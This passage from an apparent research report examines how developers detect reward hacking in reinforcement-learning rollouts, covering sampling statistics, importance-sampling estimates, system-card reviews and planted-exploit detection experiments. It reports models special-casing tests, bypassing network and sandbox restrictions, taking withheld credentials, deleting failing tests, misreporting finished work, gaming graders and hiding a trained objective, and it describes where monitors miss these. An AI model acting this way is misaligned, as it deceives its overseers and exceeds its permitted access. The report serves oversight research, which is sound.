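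Other exploits never become common. The policy may need an opportunity that few tasks offer, such as a password left in a file, and training can't reinforce the behaviour in tasks where it is impossible. Suppose a policy breaks into another system in one rollout out of 100,000. Someone would have to read about 300,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing this, but the whole run contains only 200,000. If the run included two such rollouts, a person who read a random half of it would miss both a quarter of the time.

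Reading only high-scoring rollouts might reduce the number of reads to 30,000, or 600 working days, but only if the break-in raises the score. Kaur similarly concludes that public safety benchmarks have enough test prompts to detect frequent kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too few to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

The harm a miss would do should therefore influence the design prevalence. Meletis and colleagues describe a method that adds the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of error, which is the probability of missing an infection multiplied by the damage it would do. A team could reasonably accept a high chance of missing a formatting trick in 0.1% of rollouts, but not the same chance of missing a break-in. No practical amount of random reading makes the chance of missing the break-in small, so the team has to rely on other methods, such as searching every log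 for particular actions or using automated monitors to choose what people read.

### Several rollouts from the same task

The formula assumes independent reads, but training algorithms such as GRPO produce groups of attempts at the same task. Several attempts in a group may use the same loophole in the task's tests, but none can if the tests have no loophole. A reader who has read one attempt therefore learns less from seven more at the same task than from seven at other tasks.

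Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical in the respect that matters. Stevenson gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for m reads from each group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

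The effective sample size is the number of reads divided by the design effect. Suppose the 600 high-scoring rollouts in the example consist of eight attempts at each of 75 tasks, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.1, so the 600 reads provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. If all 600 are clean, the upper limit on prevalence is about 1.5%, compared with 0.5% if the reads were independent.

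In the extreme case where either all eight attempts at a task use the exploit or none do, the 600 reads are only as informative as 75 independent ones. The chance of finding an exploit at 0.5% prevalence then drops from 95% to 31%. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the correction is only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one example, since Stevenson presents it as a way to compensate for lost precision. The correction is also too small if the reader takes many attempts from some tasks and few from others.

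The right value of ρ is hard to know. Stevenson reports that for non-communicable diseases it typically lies between 0 and 0.05, and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. Language models can be far more repetitive. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Any number of repeats gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent observations. These correlations may be too high for rollouts, because a rating is a much simpler output than a long coding session.

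*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models' test results, cites work in which accounting for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard errors. Tripling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of nine. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report the intraclass correlation (ρ) whenever they run an AI agent repeatedly on the same queries. Developers who already have a count of a known exploit could calculate ρ for it from their logs.

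A clean sample gives no information about ρ, because it has no exploits to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no related adverse events in 10,249 treatments of 2,424 children. It calculates the upper limit on the event rate for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 between treatments of the same child. With a correction only for repeated treatment, the rule of three gives limits of about 0.03%, 0.08% and 0.12%. A team could report a clean sample of rollouts in the same way, or avoid most of the problem by reading one rollout per task.

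### Exploits confined to one environment

Sampling each environment separately can make an exploit much easier to find. Suppose a run has 20 environments of equal size, and in one of them 10% of high-scoring rollouts contain an exploit. The exploit then appears in 0.5% of all high-scoring rollouts, so a pooled sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including it. A sample of 50 from the affected environment alone has a 99.5% chance.

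The reader doesn't know in advance which environment is affected, and reading 50 rollouts from each means reading 1,000 in all. In this example, a pooled sample of 1,000 would do almost as well, with a 99.3% chance of including at least one hack. But real environments differ in size. If the affected one supplies only 1% of the high-scoring rollouts, a pooled sample of 1,000 includes about ten from it, and the chance falls to about 63%. Taking 50 from each environment keeps it at 99.5%.

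Sampling each environment separately also supports more specific claims. If 1,000 rollouts pooled across environments show no reward hacking, the upper limit on average prevalence is 0.3%, but prevalence in one environment could still be much higher. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Fifty clean reads from one environment put the upper limit for that environment at 6%. The same paper warns that the rule can make an event that nobody observed look more frequent than it is. Ten clean reads give an upper limit of about 26% by the exact formula, which is a reason to read more rollouts, not evidence that hacking is common in that environment.

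An average exploit rate can also obscure differences between kinds of exploit. At EleutherAI's third checkpoint, the overall rate was 0.45%, but four of the ten kinds of exploit did not appear in 64 attempts at each of their 62 tasks. At the last checkpoint, the model used those four kinds in 44% of attempts.

### From a high-reward sample to an overall rate

If readers find exploits in 4% of high-scoring rollouts, the rate among all rollouts could be higher or lower. To estimate it, they have to give each find a weight of one divided by the probability that the sampling plan would select that rollout:

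estimated overall rate = (1 / total rollouts) × sum over finds of (1 / selection probability)

Suppose a checkpoint has 10,000 rollouts. The reader samples 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring rollouts, each with a selection probability of 0.1, and 90 of the other 9,000, each with a selection probability of 0.01. The reader finds exploits in four of the 100 high-scoring rollouts and one of the 90 others. The unweighted rate is 5 out of 190, or 2.6%. After weighting, the four high-scoring exploits represent 40 rollouts and the other one represents 100, so the estimated overall rate is 140 out of 10,000, or 1.4%.

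That estimate is unstable because one rollout accounts for most of it. Without that rollout, the estimate would fall to 0.4%, although finding no hacking in 90 reads would still be consistent with a prevalence of about 3% in the lower-scoring group. A few random reads are therefore useful for noticing unexpected behaviour but give only a rough estimate of the overall rate.

If the reader reads only high-scoring rollouts, the others have a selection probability of zero, and no weighting can correct for that. Skipping the longest rollouts causes the same problem, and long rollouts may well differ from short ones. *SignalCount* gives no estimate if more than 20% of the sampled documents are too large for its classifier.

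### Estimating exploits before they are common

EleutherAI used importance sampling, a related kind of weighting, to estimate the rate of exploits that a model almost never produces. Researchers draw from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then weight each result by how likely it was under the original distribution. If this worked well, developers could check whether the expected number of exploits in a whole training run was close to zero without reading enormous samples.

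The team built coding problems with one known loophole each. Two checkers scored every solution, one with the loophole and one without, and a solution counted as an exploit if it passed only the checker with the loophole. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model, on 14 kinds of exploit and tested it on ten others.

To make exploits more common in the sample, the team fine-tuned a second copy, the donor, on problems paired with exploiting solutions but with no reasoning in between. Asked to reason anyway, the donor usually wrote about how to exploit the checker in the cases where it succeeded. The team took the first few words of that reasoning as a prefix and let the original model continue from there. It then calculated:

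estimated exploit rate = average of [1 if exploit, 0 if not] × (probability of the prefix under the original model / probability of the prefix under the donor)

If the donor writes a certain prefix once in ten attempts and the original model writes it once in 100,000, an exploit that follows the prefix counts as 0.0001 of an exploit, because the original model is 10,000 times less likely to start that way. To check the estimates, the team also ran the model without prefixes, 64 times per problem at the first five checkpoints and three times per problem at the last three checkpoints.

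| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate | Estimate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% | 0.028 |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 35% | 140% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 44% | 110% | 2.5 |
| 228 | 61% | 110% | 1.7 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 60 to 100,000. A developer who relied on the first estimate would have expected three exploits in a billion attempts, while the real rate was about three in 10,000. The estimates became roughly right only once ordinary sampling could also find the exploits. The last three estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a real rate but can happen in importance sampling when a few results have very large weights.

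In theory, the method is unbiased when averaged over a huge number of samples, but in practice it misses exploits that begin in ways the donor rarely writes. The team searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such words, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Early exploits mostly looked like accidents, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploiting code, whereas the donor's prefixes pointed towards exploitation from the start. A human reader who searched early rollouts for signs of intent would also miss most of the exploits.

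The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The team tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that later passed 10% gets a higher score than one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The donor method scored 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. With three checkpoints, prefixes from a donor of a different model family scored 0.82, and prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52.

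The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because there were only 16 predictions, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained on exploits. The task was therefore mostly to distinguish those models from the one that had been. EleutherAI acknowledges this, and did not test the method in a reinforcement learning run. The donor also needs examples of exploits to learn from, and the team warns that a model may find other exploits that nobody is monitoring.

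## What developers report from their own training runs

People can read only a tiny share of a large training run, so Anthropic has a language model read a large sample first. Researchers then look at some of the results. The company describes these reviews in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

### Counting known exploits

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and has been building tools to monitor reinforcement learning since that model. Sonnet 3.7 and several later models often special-cased tests by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. In the median task, such code would return the right number for the lists in the tests but might return a wrong one for other lists.

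Monitoring began with a few classifiers, models that label whether a rollout contains a particular kind of exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the rate at which a classifier found hacking in a subset of the training data: 10% for Opus 4.1, 2% for Sonnet 4.5, and 1% for both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

That looks like a large improvement, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the subset. If the subset contains an unusual number of environments prone to reward hacking, the rates are higher than in training as a whole. Since Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Anthropic has also told the policy in many coding environments, including the most easily hacked ones, that reward hacking is acceptable there, a measure that reduced wider misbehaviour in its 2025 study. An exploit in such an environment still reveals a weakness in the scorer, but it doesn't show that the policy disobeyed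 its instructions. A reader needs the full prompt to know whether it did.

Anthropic also compared two ways of counting special-casing on hard coding problems from training, where earlier models had often cheated. A classifier flagged 14% of Opus 4.1's attempts, while 7% of its solutions failed hidden tests. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 6% and 3%. The classifier may have flagged some honest solutions, or some special-cased code may have passed the hidden tests, and someone would have to read the flagged solutions to find out.

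### How the general reviews work

A classifier for special-casing will probably miss an unfamiliar exploit, so for Opus 4.5 Anthropic added a general review for warning signs it might otherwise have missed. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand rollouts from much of the training run.

Anthropic used recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises parts of a long text and then summarises those summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, then scored each one for how surprising or concerning the behaviour in it was. Because the score depends on the summary, an exploit left out of the summary can't raise it. There is a real risk of leaving out exploits that take up a single line or look like routine work.

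Anthropic used the same method and the same summarising model for Opus 4.6, according to the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026). It changed the summariser for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. The Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026) also states that several researchers read summaries and related rollouts at many points during training. The Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

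| Policy | Card published | Model that wrote and scored the summaries | What people read | Rates from the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Unfaithful reasoning on about 1% of science and mathematics questions |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | None |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Summaries and related rollouts, number not stated | Network bypass attempted in about 0.05% of rollouts and successful in about 0.01%; access escalation in about 0.2% |
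| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Summaries and related rollouts, number not stated | Speculation about graders in roughly 0.1% of rollouts |

The best indication of how much people read comes from the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that experts manually inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts sampled by a variety of means", and that the whole assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. The assessment also covered safety tests and trial use inside the company, so an unknown share of those transcripts came from training. Even if all of them did, people read at most a few percent as many transcripts as the summariser processed.

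A random sample of a thousand rollouts would have had only about a one in ten chance of including a successful network bypass. The researchers probably saw this behaviour because the summaries led them to it. If so, they could judge what the summariser flagged but had little chance of catching a rare exploit that it missed.

Anthropic does not mention using reward to choose rollouts for these reviews, so the reviews are poor evidence of the value of reading high-scoring rollouts in particular. A broad sample can, however, include failed attempts to cheat, and about four in five of Mythos Preview's network bypass attempts failed.

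### What the reviews found

Anthropic's most notable finding for Mythos Preview was that the model occasionally got around internet restrictions in some training environments and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through the task. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. In a separate test, Mythos Preview used the same technique when another model explicitly asked it to find a way out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, so the training review had identified a capability that also mattered outside training.

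In a sample of 300,000 rollouts, the reported rates would correspond to about 150 attempts and 30 successes. That is enough for a reasonable estimate if the sample was random and the summariser caught most cases. Anthropic doesn't give a sampling plan or a detection rate, so neither condition is certain. If the summariser caught only half the attempts, the true attempt rate would be about 0.1%.

The overall rate is also calculated over every training episode, including many from tasks with no internet restriction to bypass and others where the internet would not help. Anthropic says the behaviour was rare even where it could have worked and been useful, but gives no separate rate for those tasks. A developer deciding which environments to repair would need that rate more than the overall one.

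More often, the policy responded to an obstacle by gaining more access to the computer it was working on. In some rollouts it reached a command line from a graphical interface that was supposed to prevent this. In others it slipped commands into a tool's arguments or recovered information that was deliberately hidden from it. Instructions to avoid such actions did not always work. The 0.2% figure for this behaviour is the rate at which the summarisation tool flagged it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flags people confirmed.

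These rates cover specific behaviours, and the review gives no total for reward hacking. It also reports, without rates, that the policy deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault, invented missing input data, and cited sources it had not consulted. Adding the published rates together would therefore underestimate how often Mythos Preview cheated, unless most of the flags were false.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most notable finding was that the policy mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In roughly one rollout in 1,000, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from the task's stated purpose. In some cases it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In others it worked out the scoring formula by trying candidate formulas against a known baseline score, then optimised for that formula directly.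 It also submitted answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

A reader can recognise this kind of reward hacking only by comparing the reasoning with the answer and the task, because the submitted work may look normal. The same review also found the policy recovering reference solutions from Git history and build caches, but that leaves obvious traces in the command log.

It is unclear how much more common mentions of graders became. Anthropic calls the comparison with earlier models anecdotal, and it had also switched to a newer summariser, which might have detected more of them. Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects how much a review finds. In a separate audit that used simulated scenarios, Anthropic found Mythos Preview far more effective than earlier models at drawing out concerning behaviour. But a model that is good at provoking misbehaviour may not be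 equally good at spotting it in a summary.

During Opus 4.5's training, the policy's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive on about 1% of the science and mathematics questions. Typically it reasoned confidently to one answer and then gave a different one. Anthropic thinks the policy most likely recognised the question from training and returned the correct answer from memory. If so, it was earning reward without doing the reasoning the question was meant to teach, which a reader can't detect from the answer alone.

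In one example, an early version of Opus 4.5 was given an ambiguous question about an image. It repeatedly stated that the answer was F, but each time wrote E as its final answer. It eventually settled on E, which the scorer counted as correct. In the part of the reasoning that Anthropic published, the model wrote that it seemed to have a block about writing F.

Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6 lists behaviours to look for when reading rollouts, but does not give their rates. The most common concerns were misreported tool results, actions that went beyond the request, and reasoning that swung back and forth between answers. Anthropic also saw invented stock prices and claims that a program was finished when it had passed only some of its tests. Anthropic cautions that training was still changing many of these behaviours, so the findings do not directly describe the finished model.

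All four reviews end with a similar reassurance that Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected goals and no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising actions, except ones roughly aimed at solving the task. Reward hacking is usually aimed at completing the task, at least as the scorer measures it, so a policy that deceives its grader to get a better score could fall under that exception.

### A habit that cost three days of training

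Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview training in February 2026 after somebody noticed a pattern in the policy's behavior. According to Anthropic, the policy had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the policy had started writing the notes in tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

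Both habits are less blatant than overwriting a test file. A single comment addressed to a reviewer could be left over from the task, and a single caveat could be sensible. The problem becomes clear when the same note turns up in unrelated tasks, so it helps to read rollouts from several environments side by side. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the policy had learned the habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again. The company doesn't say whether a person or an automated monitor noticed the problem first, or how common the notes were by then.

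Anthropic described the rollback publicly in August. The Mythos Preview card, published in April, mentions neither the notes nor the piled-up disclaimers in its account of the training review, possibly because the final model did not inherit the discarded training. Someone who relied on that account would not have known that reward hacking had forced the company to restart part of the run. Developers choose what to include in these accounts, and they can't include exploits they never found.

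### Reviewing environments as well as rollouts

People or models review an environment by examining the task, the tools and the scorer, and asking how a policy might cheat. They can do this before training starts, and fixing an exploit can block it in every later rollout. But they have to think of the exploit themselves. Reading rollouts takes less foresight because the policy may already have found the exploit, but by then training may have rewarded it.

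By spring 2026, Anthropic was running an automated review of all its environments before and during training runs, but people had to decide what to do about each environment it flagged. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and configuration errors were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Rewards and environments now have to meet a common specification. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Each of these had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

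The 10% figure is far higher than the rates for Mythos Preview's rollouts, but the two don't conflict. It is the share of environments with problems, including broken tasks and configuration errors as well as opportunities to cheat. A policy might also use a loophole in very few attempts, or never find it.

Anthropic's reviewers also mistakenly dismissed some correct automated flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. It is tightening the rules for dismissing flags. It is also trying to make the flags more precise, which suggests that many were false alarms. Reviewers who have seen many false alarms may well be too quick to dismiss a correct flag. The automated checks missed other flawed environments entirely.

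Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On 31 August it reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed with a new classifier. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review, and others pending an updated classifier.

This shows that Anthropic wanted human judgement before reopening some of its riskiest environments. It is weaker evidence about reading rollouts, because the company refers to manual review of environments and doesn't specify whether reviewers would also read old rollouts from them. They would have good reason to, since those rollouts would show which weaknesses a policy had actually used.

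### What the training reviews did not predict

Reviewers who see an exploit in training may not realise what it will lead to in real use. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and then recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. In others, the model searched the memory of running programs and found login credentials that Anthropic had withheld from it.

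Monitoring during training had shown what Anthropic calls "loosely-analogous" reward hacking, which raised some concern. But the researchers could not tell how it would carry over to real work, and they admit they were unaware of the level of risk when they first gave staff access to the model. Reading more rollouts might not have helped much, since they had already seen related behaviour. They also needed to know how the model would act with real credentials and shared computers, which the training environments could not fully show.

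Before staff got access to the model, a team spent 24 hours testing it, which included reviewing its recent behaviour in training environments. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It did notice that the model claimed to have completed steps it had not and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics. The model's competence made these problems harder, but not impossible, to spot in transcripts. The test did not reveal the most concerning behaviours that appeared later. Anthropic says this was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare and take many transcripts to find, and partly because the short deadline encouraged people to focus on blatant failures.

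Some of this behaviour has continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which also includes a training data review, reports that during internal use the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for bypass attempts in Mythos Preview's training, because one task can involve many completions and training tasks differ from employees' work.

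There is also evidence that the text of a rollout can leave out relevant reasoning. Anthropic monitors some of its models' internal activity on training rollouts, using patterns it associates with concepts such as deception. For Opus 4.5, it tracked a hand-picked set of these patterns on a subset of rollouts and saw no substantial increase during training in the patterns for deception or awareness of being tested.

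In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found evidence in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one case, it appeared to be working out how to disguise certain actions so that the grader would not notice them. Interpreting internal activity is less certain than reading text, and Anthropic gives no rate for these episodes. But a person or summariser searching the written reasoning for mentions of a grader would have missed them, and could have recognised the problem only from the model's actions.

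## Experiments with exploits planted by the researchers

Anthropic can report what its reviews found but not what they missed, because nobody knows how many exploits its training rollouts contained. If researchers plant an exploit themselves and know which rollouts contain it, they can count how many of those rollouts a reader or automated monitor misses.

Researchers can plant the exploit in the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a mock filesystem with a hidden solution file, and a program can check whether the policy has opened it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. Its stated reason is that human experts and LLM judges may fail when they inspect rollouts afterwards.

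Another option is to edit finished rollouts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, took records of AI agents doing machine-learning research and had a language model insert commands that cheat, then change the later terminal output to match. The resulting test set, HackBench, contains 128 of these edited rollouts and 41 with natural exploits. A typical rollout has 264 commands, one of which is a cheat, and every model the team tested as a monitor missed many of the cheats. Unlike the inserted cheats, the natural exploits had to be found, and the team did this by screening rollouts with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test set lacks any that this model overlooked.

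Planted exploits may not resemble real ones. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a testbed in which the policy can overwrite the program that evaluates it, and warns that production systems don't usually allow this. The detection rate for planted exploits may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for exploits that arise on their own.

### A judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the exploit in the reward. In their system, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores each output for quality. A second judge checks only whether the output has a certain feature, such as praise for itself, and adds a bonus if it does:

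proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The policy, a small open model (Qwen3-4B), trains on the total. The researchers record the two parts separately so they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus instead of doing better work. The clean score comes from a language model too, so it is not the true reward. To check it, two of the researchers scored outputs by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

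The team tried four features: particular words, polite or reassuring phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. It tested each one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The policy learned the exploit in six of the eight runs. It never learned to use polite phrases on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, possibly because those features are rare in answers to such tasks. The judge was still flawed in these two runs, so a reader who correctly found no exploit in the rollouts could not have concluded that the judge had no flaw.

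Some of the exploits hurt performance. The policy that learned self-praise on HealthBench scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus.

### When an exploit starts to spread

Wang and colleagues define the onset of an exploit as the first training step at which two measures each reach a threshold. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the second is the exploit's prevalence among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. They average both measures over five neighbouring steps to reduce noise.

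Because the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of outputs earn it. The team used three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), for twelve combinations. It took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest results as a range. The onsets in the six runs varied from step 68 to step 478.

The second condition is close to what a reader of high-reward rollouts would see. An output with the rewarded feature needs only 0.49 from the clean judge to reach 0.99, while an output without it needs 0.99. Mediocre answers that contain the exploit therefore score as high as nearly perfect answers without it. At onset, at least 15% of these high-scoring outputs contain the exploit, so a random fifty of them would almost certainly include an example, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

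*SimHack* (2026) places the onset later, at the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts contain hacking. In the CHERRL run that rewarded certain closing phrases on HealthBench, the onset was step 91, and prevalence passed 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The stricter definition would therefore move the onset by only 10 to 20 steps in this run. The choice of definition would matter far more for the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

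Exploits tended to spread earlier when they were more closely associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful outputs and below 1 if less common. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for polite phrases (onset at step 68), 0.91 for the closing phrases (step 91) and 0.57 for self-praise (step 460). The order was the same on VerInstruct, although three runs per dataset is not much evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, readers would have trouble spotting the earliest exploits, because those would also look most like good work.

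### Five readers who knew what to look for

Five of the researchers read 120 outputs from four of the runs to check whether people could see the exploits. A third of the outputs came from before the onset, a third from around it and a third from after. The readers rated the exploit in each output as absent, weak or dominant. They did not know the training step, the score or each other's ratings.

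The five readers agreed closely. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.897. All five gave the same rating to 85 outputs (70.8%), and at least three agreed on every output. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. But in 17 outputs (14%) some readers saw an exploit and others saw none, and weak cases like these matter most to someone trying to catch an exploit early.

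However, the readers had a large advantage, because they were given a definition of the exploit with every output and had practised on labelled examples. The experiment therefore tested whether people can recognise a known exploit and agree about it, not whether they can discover an unknown one. A medical answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more questions looks merely polite to a reader who doesn't know that the judge rewards the phrase.

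The five readers' agreement does not show that they were right, since they could all have overlooked the same thing. The system records which outputs earned the bonus, so the team could have compared the ratings with that record and calculated each reader's detection rate. The team reports only how well the readers agreed with each other.

### Detectors that were not told

The automated detectors had the harder task of determining from the training logs whether the policy was reward hacking and when the hacking had started, without seeing the clean score, the bonus or a description of the exploit.

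One detector was a fixed monitor that read 48 rollouts per run, three at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It judged each step without access to earlier ones. A second version also saw the proxy reward. Each version missed the exploit in three of six runs.

The other main detector was an agent that could choose which steps to read, run its own calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. It found all six exploits. Both detectors used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the difference in their results came from how they worked.

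| What the judge rewarded | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate, without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alert |
| Closing phrases, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alert |
| Words such as "empower", VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alert |
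| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The fixed monitor's sample was probably large enough to include the exploits that started early. If ten of its 16 steps came after the onset and 20% of outputs contained the exploit from then on, the 30 outputs it read at those steps would have included at least one example 99.9% of the time. More likely, the monitor read the exploit without recognising it, because a friendly closing only looks suspicious next to earlier outputs without one. The self-praise run on HealthBench is less clear, since the exploit started late and left fewer steps to sample.

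The five human readers rated outputs from the HealthBench self-praise run, where the fixed monitor raised no alert. But the readers knew what to look for, while the monitor lacked that information, so this is weak evidence about whether people read better than models.

Even the fixed monitor's three successes are doubtful. It raised an alert for self-praise on VerInstruct 146 steps before the onset, which could be an early detection or a false alarm. On the run that rewarded words such as "empower", it identified the exploit as a template-like structure. The scoring counted only the step, so a detector could get credit despite giving the wrong explanation. The agent also got credit this way when it described the polite phrases as padding with commentary. But the agent's estimates were much more stable. They typically differed by about 8 steps between repeated trials, compared with more than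 160 for the fixed monitor.

Wang and colleagues also gave the logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with four different underlying models. It also found the exploit in all six runs, although some repeated trials raised no alert, and its timing was worse. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its timing errors totalled 198 steps across the six runs, compared with 120 for the specialised agent. Much of the benefit seems to come from comparing steps and counting things, which a person with access to the logs can also do.

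The specialised agent cost about five cents per run and the fixed monitor about a third of a cent. The agent's tools included checks for known kinds of reward hacking, which made the exploits easier to find. The team tested the detectors only on runs that contained an exploit, so the results give no false-positive rate, and a detector that raised an alert on every run would have missed nothing. The two runs in which the policy never learned the exploit would have been a useful comparison.

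### The advice for human auditors

The agent's successful searches followed a pattern that Wang and colleagues recommend to people. In the run that rewarded closing phrases on HealthBench, the agent first read outputs from early, middle and late in training and noticed how many of the later ones ended with "feel free". It then measured how often the phrase appeared at several steps, found the stretch where it was becoming more common, and examined that stretch closely. In the trace the team describes, the agent put the onset at step 91, which matches the reference.

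A person would do better to follow the same steps than to read only the latest high-scoring outputs. A convincing report would show that the exploit was absent or weak at first, then rose sharply and kept earning reward. A person can do most of the counting by searching the logs, so the hard part is noticing the phrase in the first place.

An agent that neglects the intermediate checkpoints can misdate the start of reward hacking. In one failed search, an agent built on a different model compared mainly the first and last checkpoints of the "empower" run. It correctly concluded that the policy was reward hacking, but dated the start to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. A developer who trusted this estimate might have returned to a checkpoint from step 600, when the exploit was already well established. The team warns that an agent can be completely confident when it makes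 this mistake.

The advice comes from a handful of searches by language models, and nobody tested it on human auditors. The policy was small and the exploits were simple. Each run had one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many that overlap, and every exploit left visible traces in the wording or layout of the output. Wang and colleagues say that subtler reward hacking may need closer comparison of meaning, a stronger outside evaluation or human auditors. For example, counting phrases would not have revealed that Opus 4.8 was submitting answers its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

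### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

The first team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models reward recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The team also trained it to conceal this objective.

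The auditors knew nothing about the model's objective or training. They were told to investigate the model for concerning behaviour. To succeed, they had to explain that the model was exploiting supposed errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. The sample included about 10,000 reinforcement learning rollouts from the highest-scoring quarter, excluding those that trained the model to conceal its objective, and 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, of which one in 10,000 came from the synthetic documents. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read the replies.

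| Team | Access | Route to the synthetic documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
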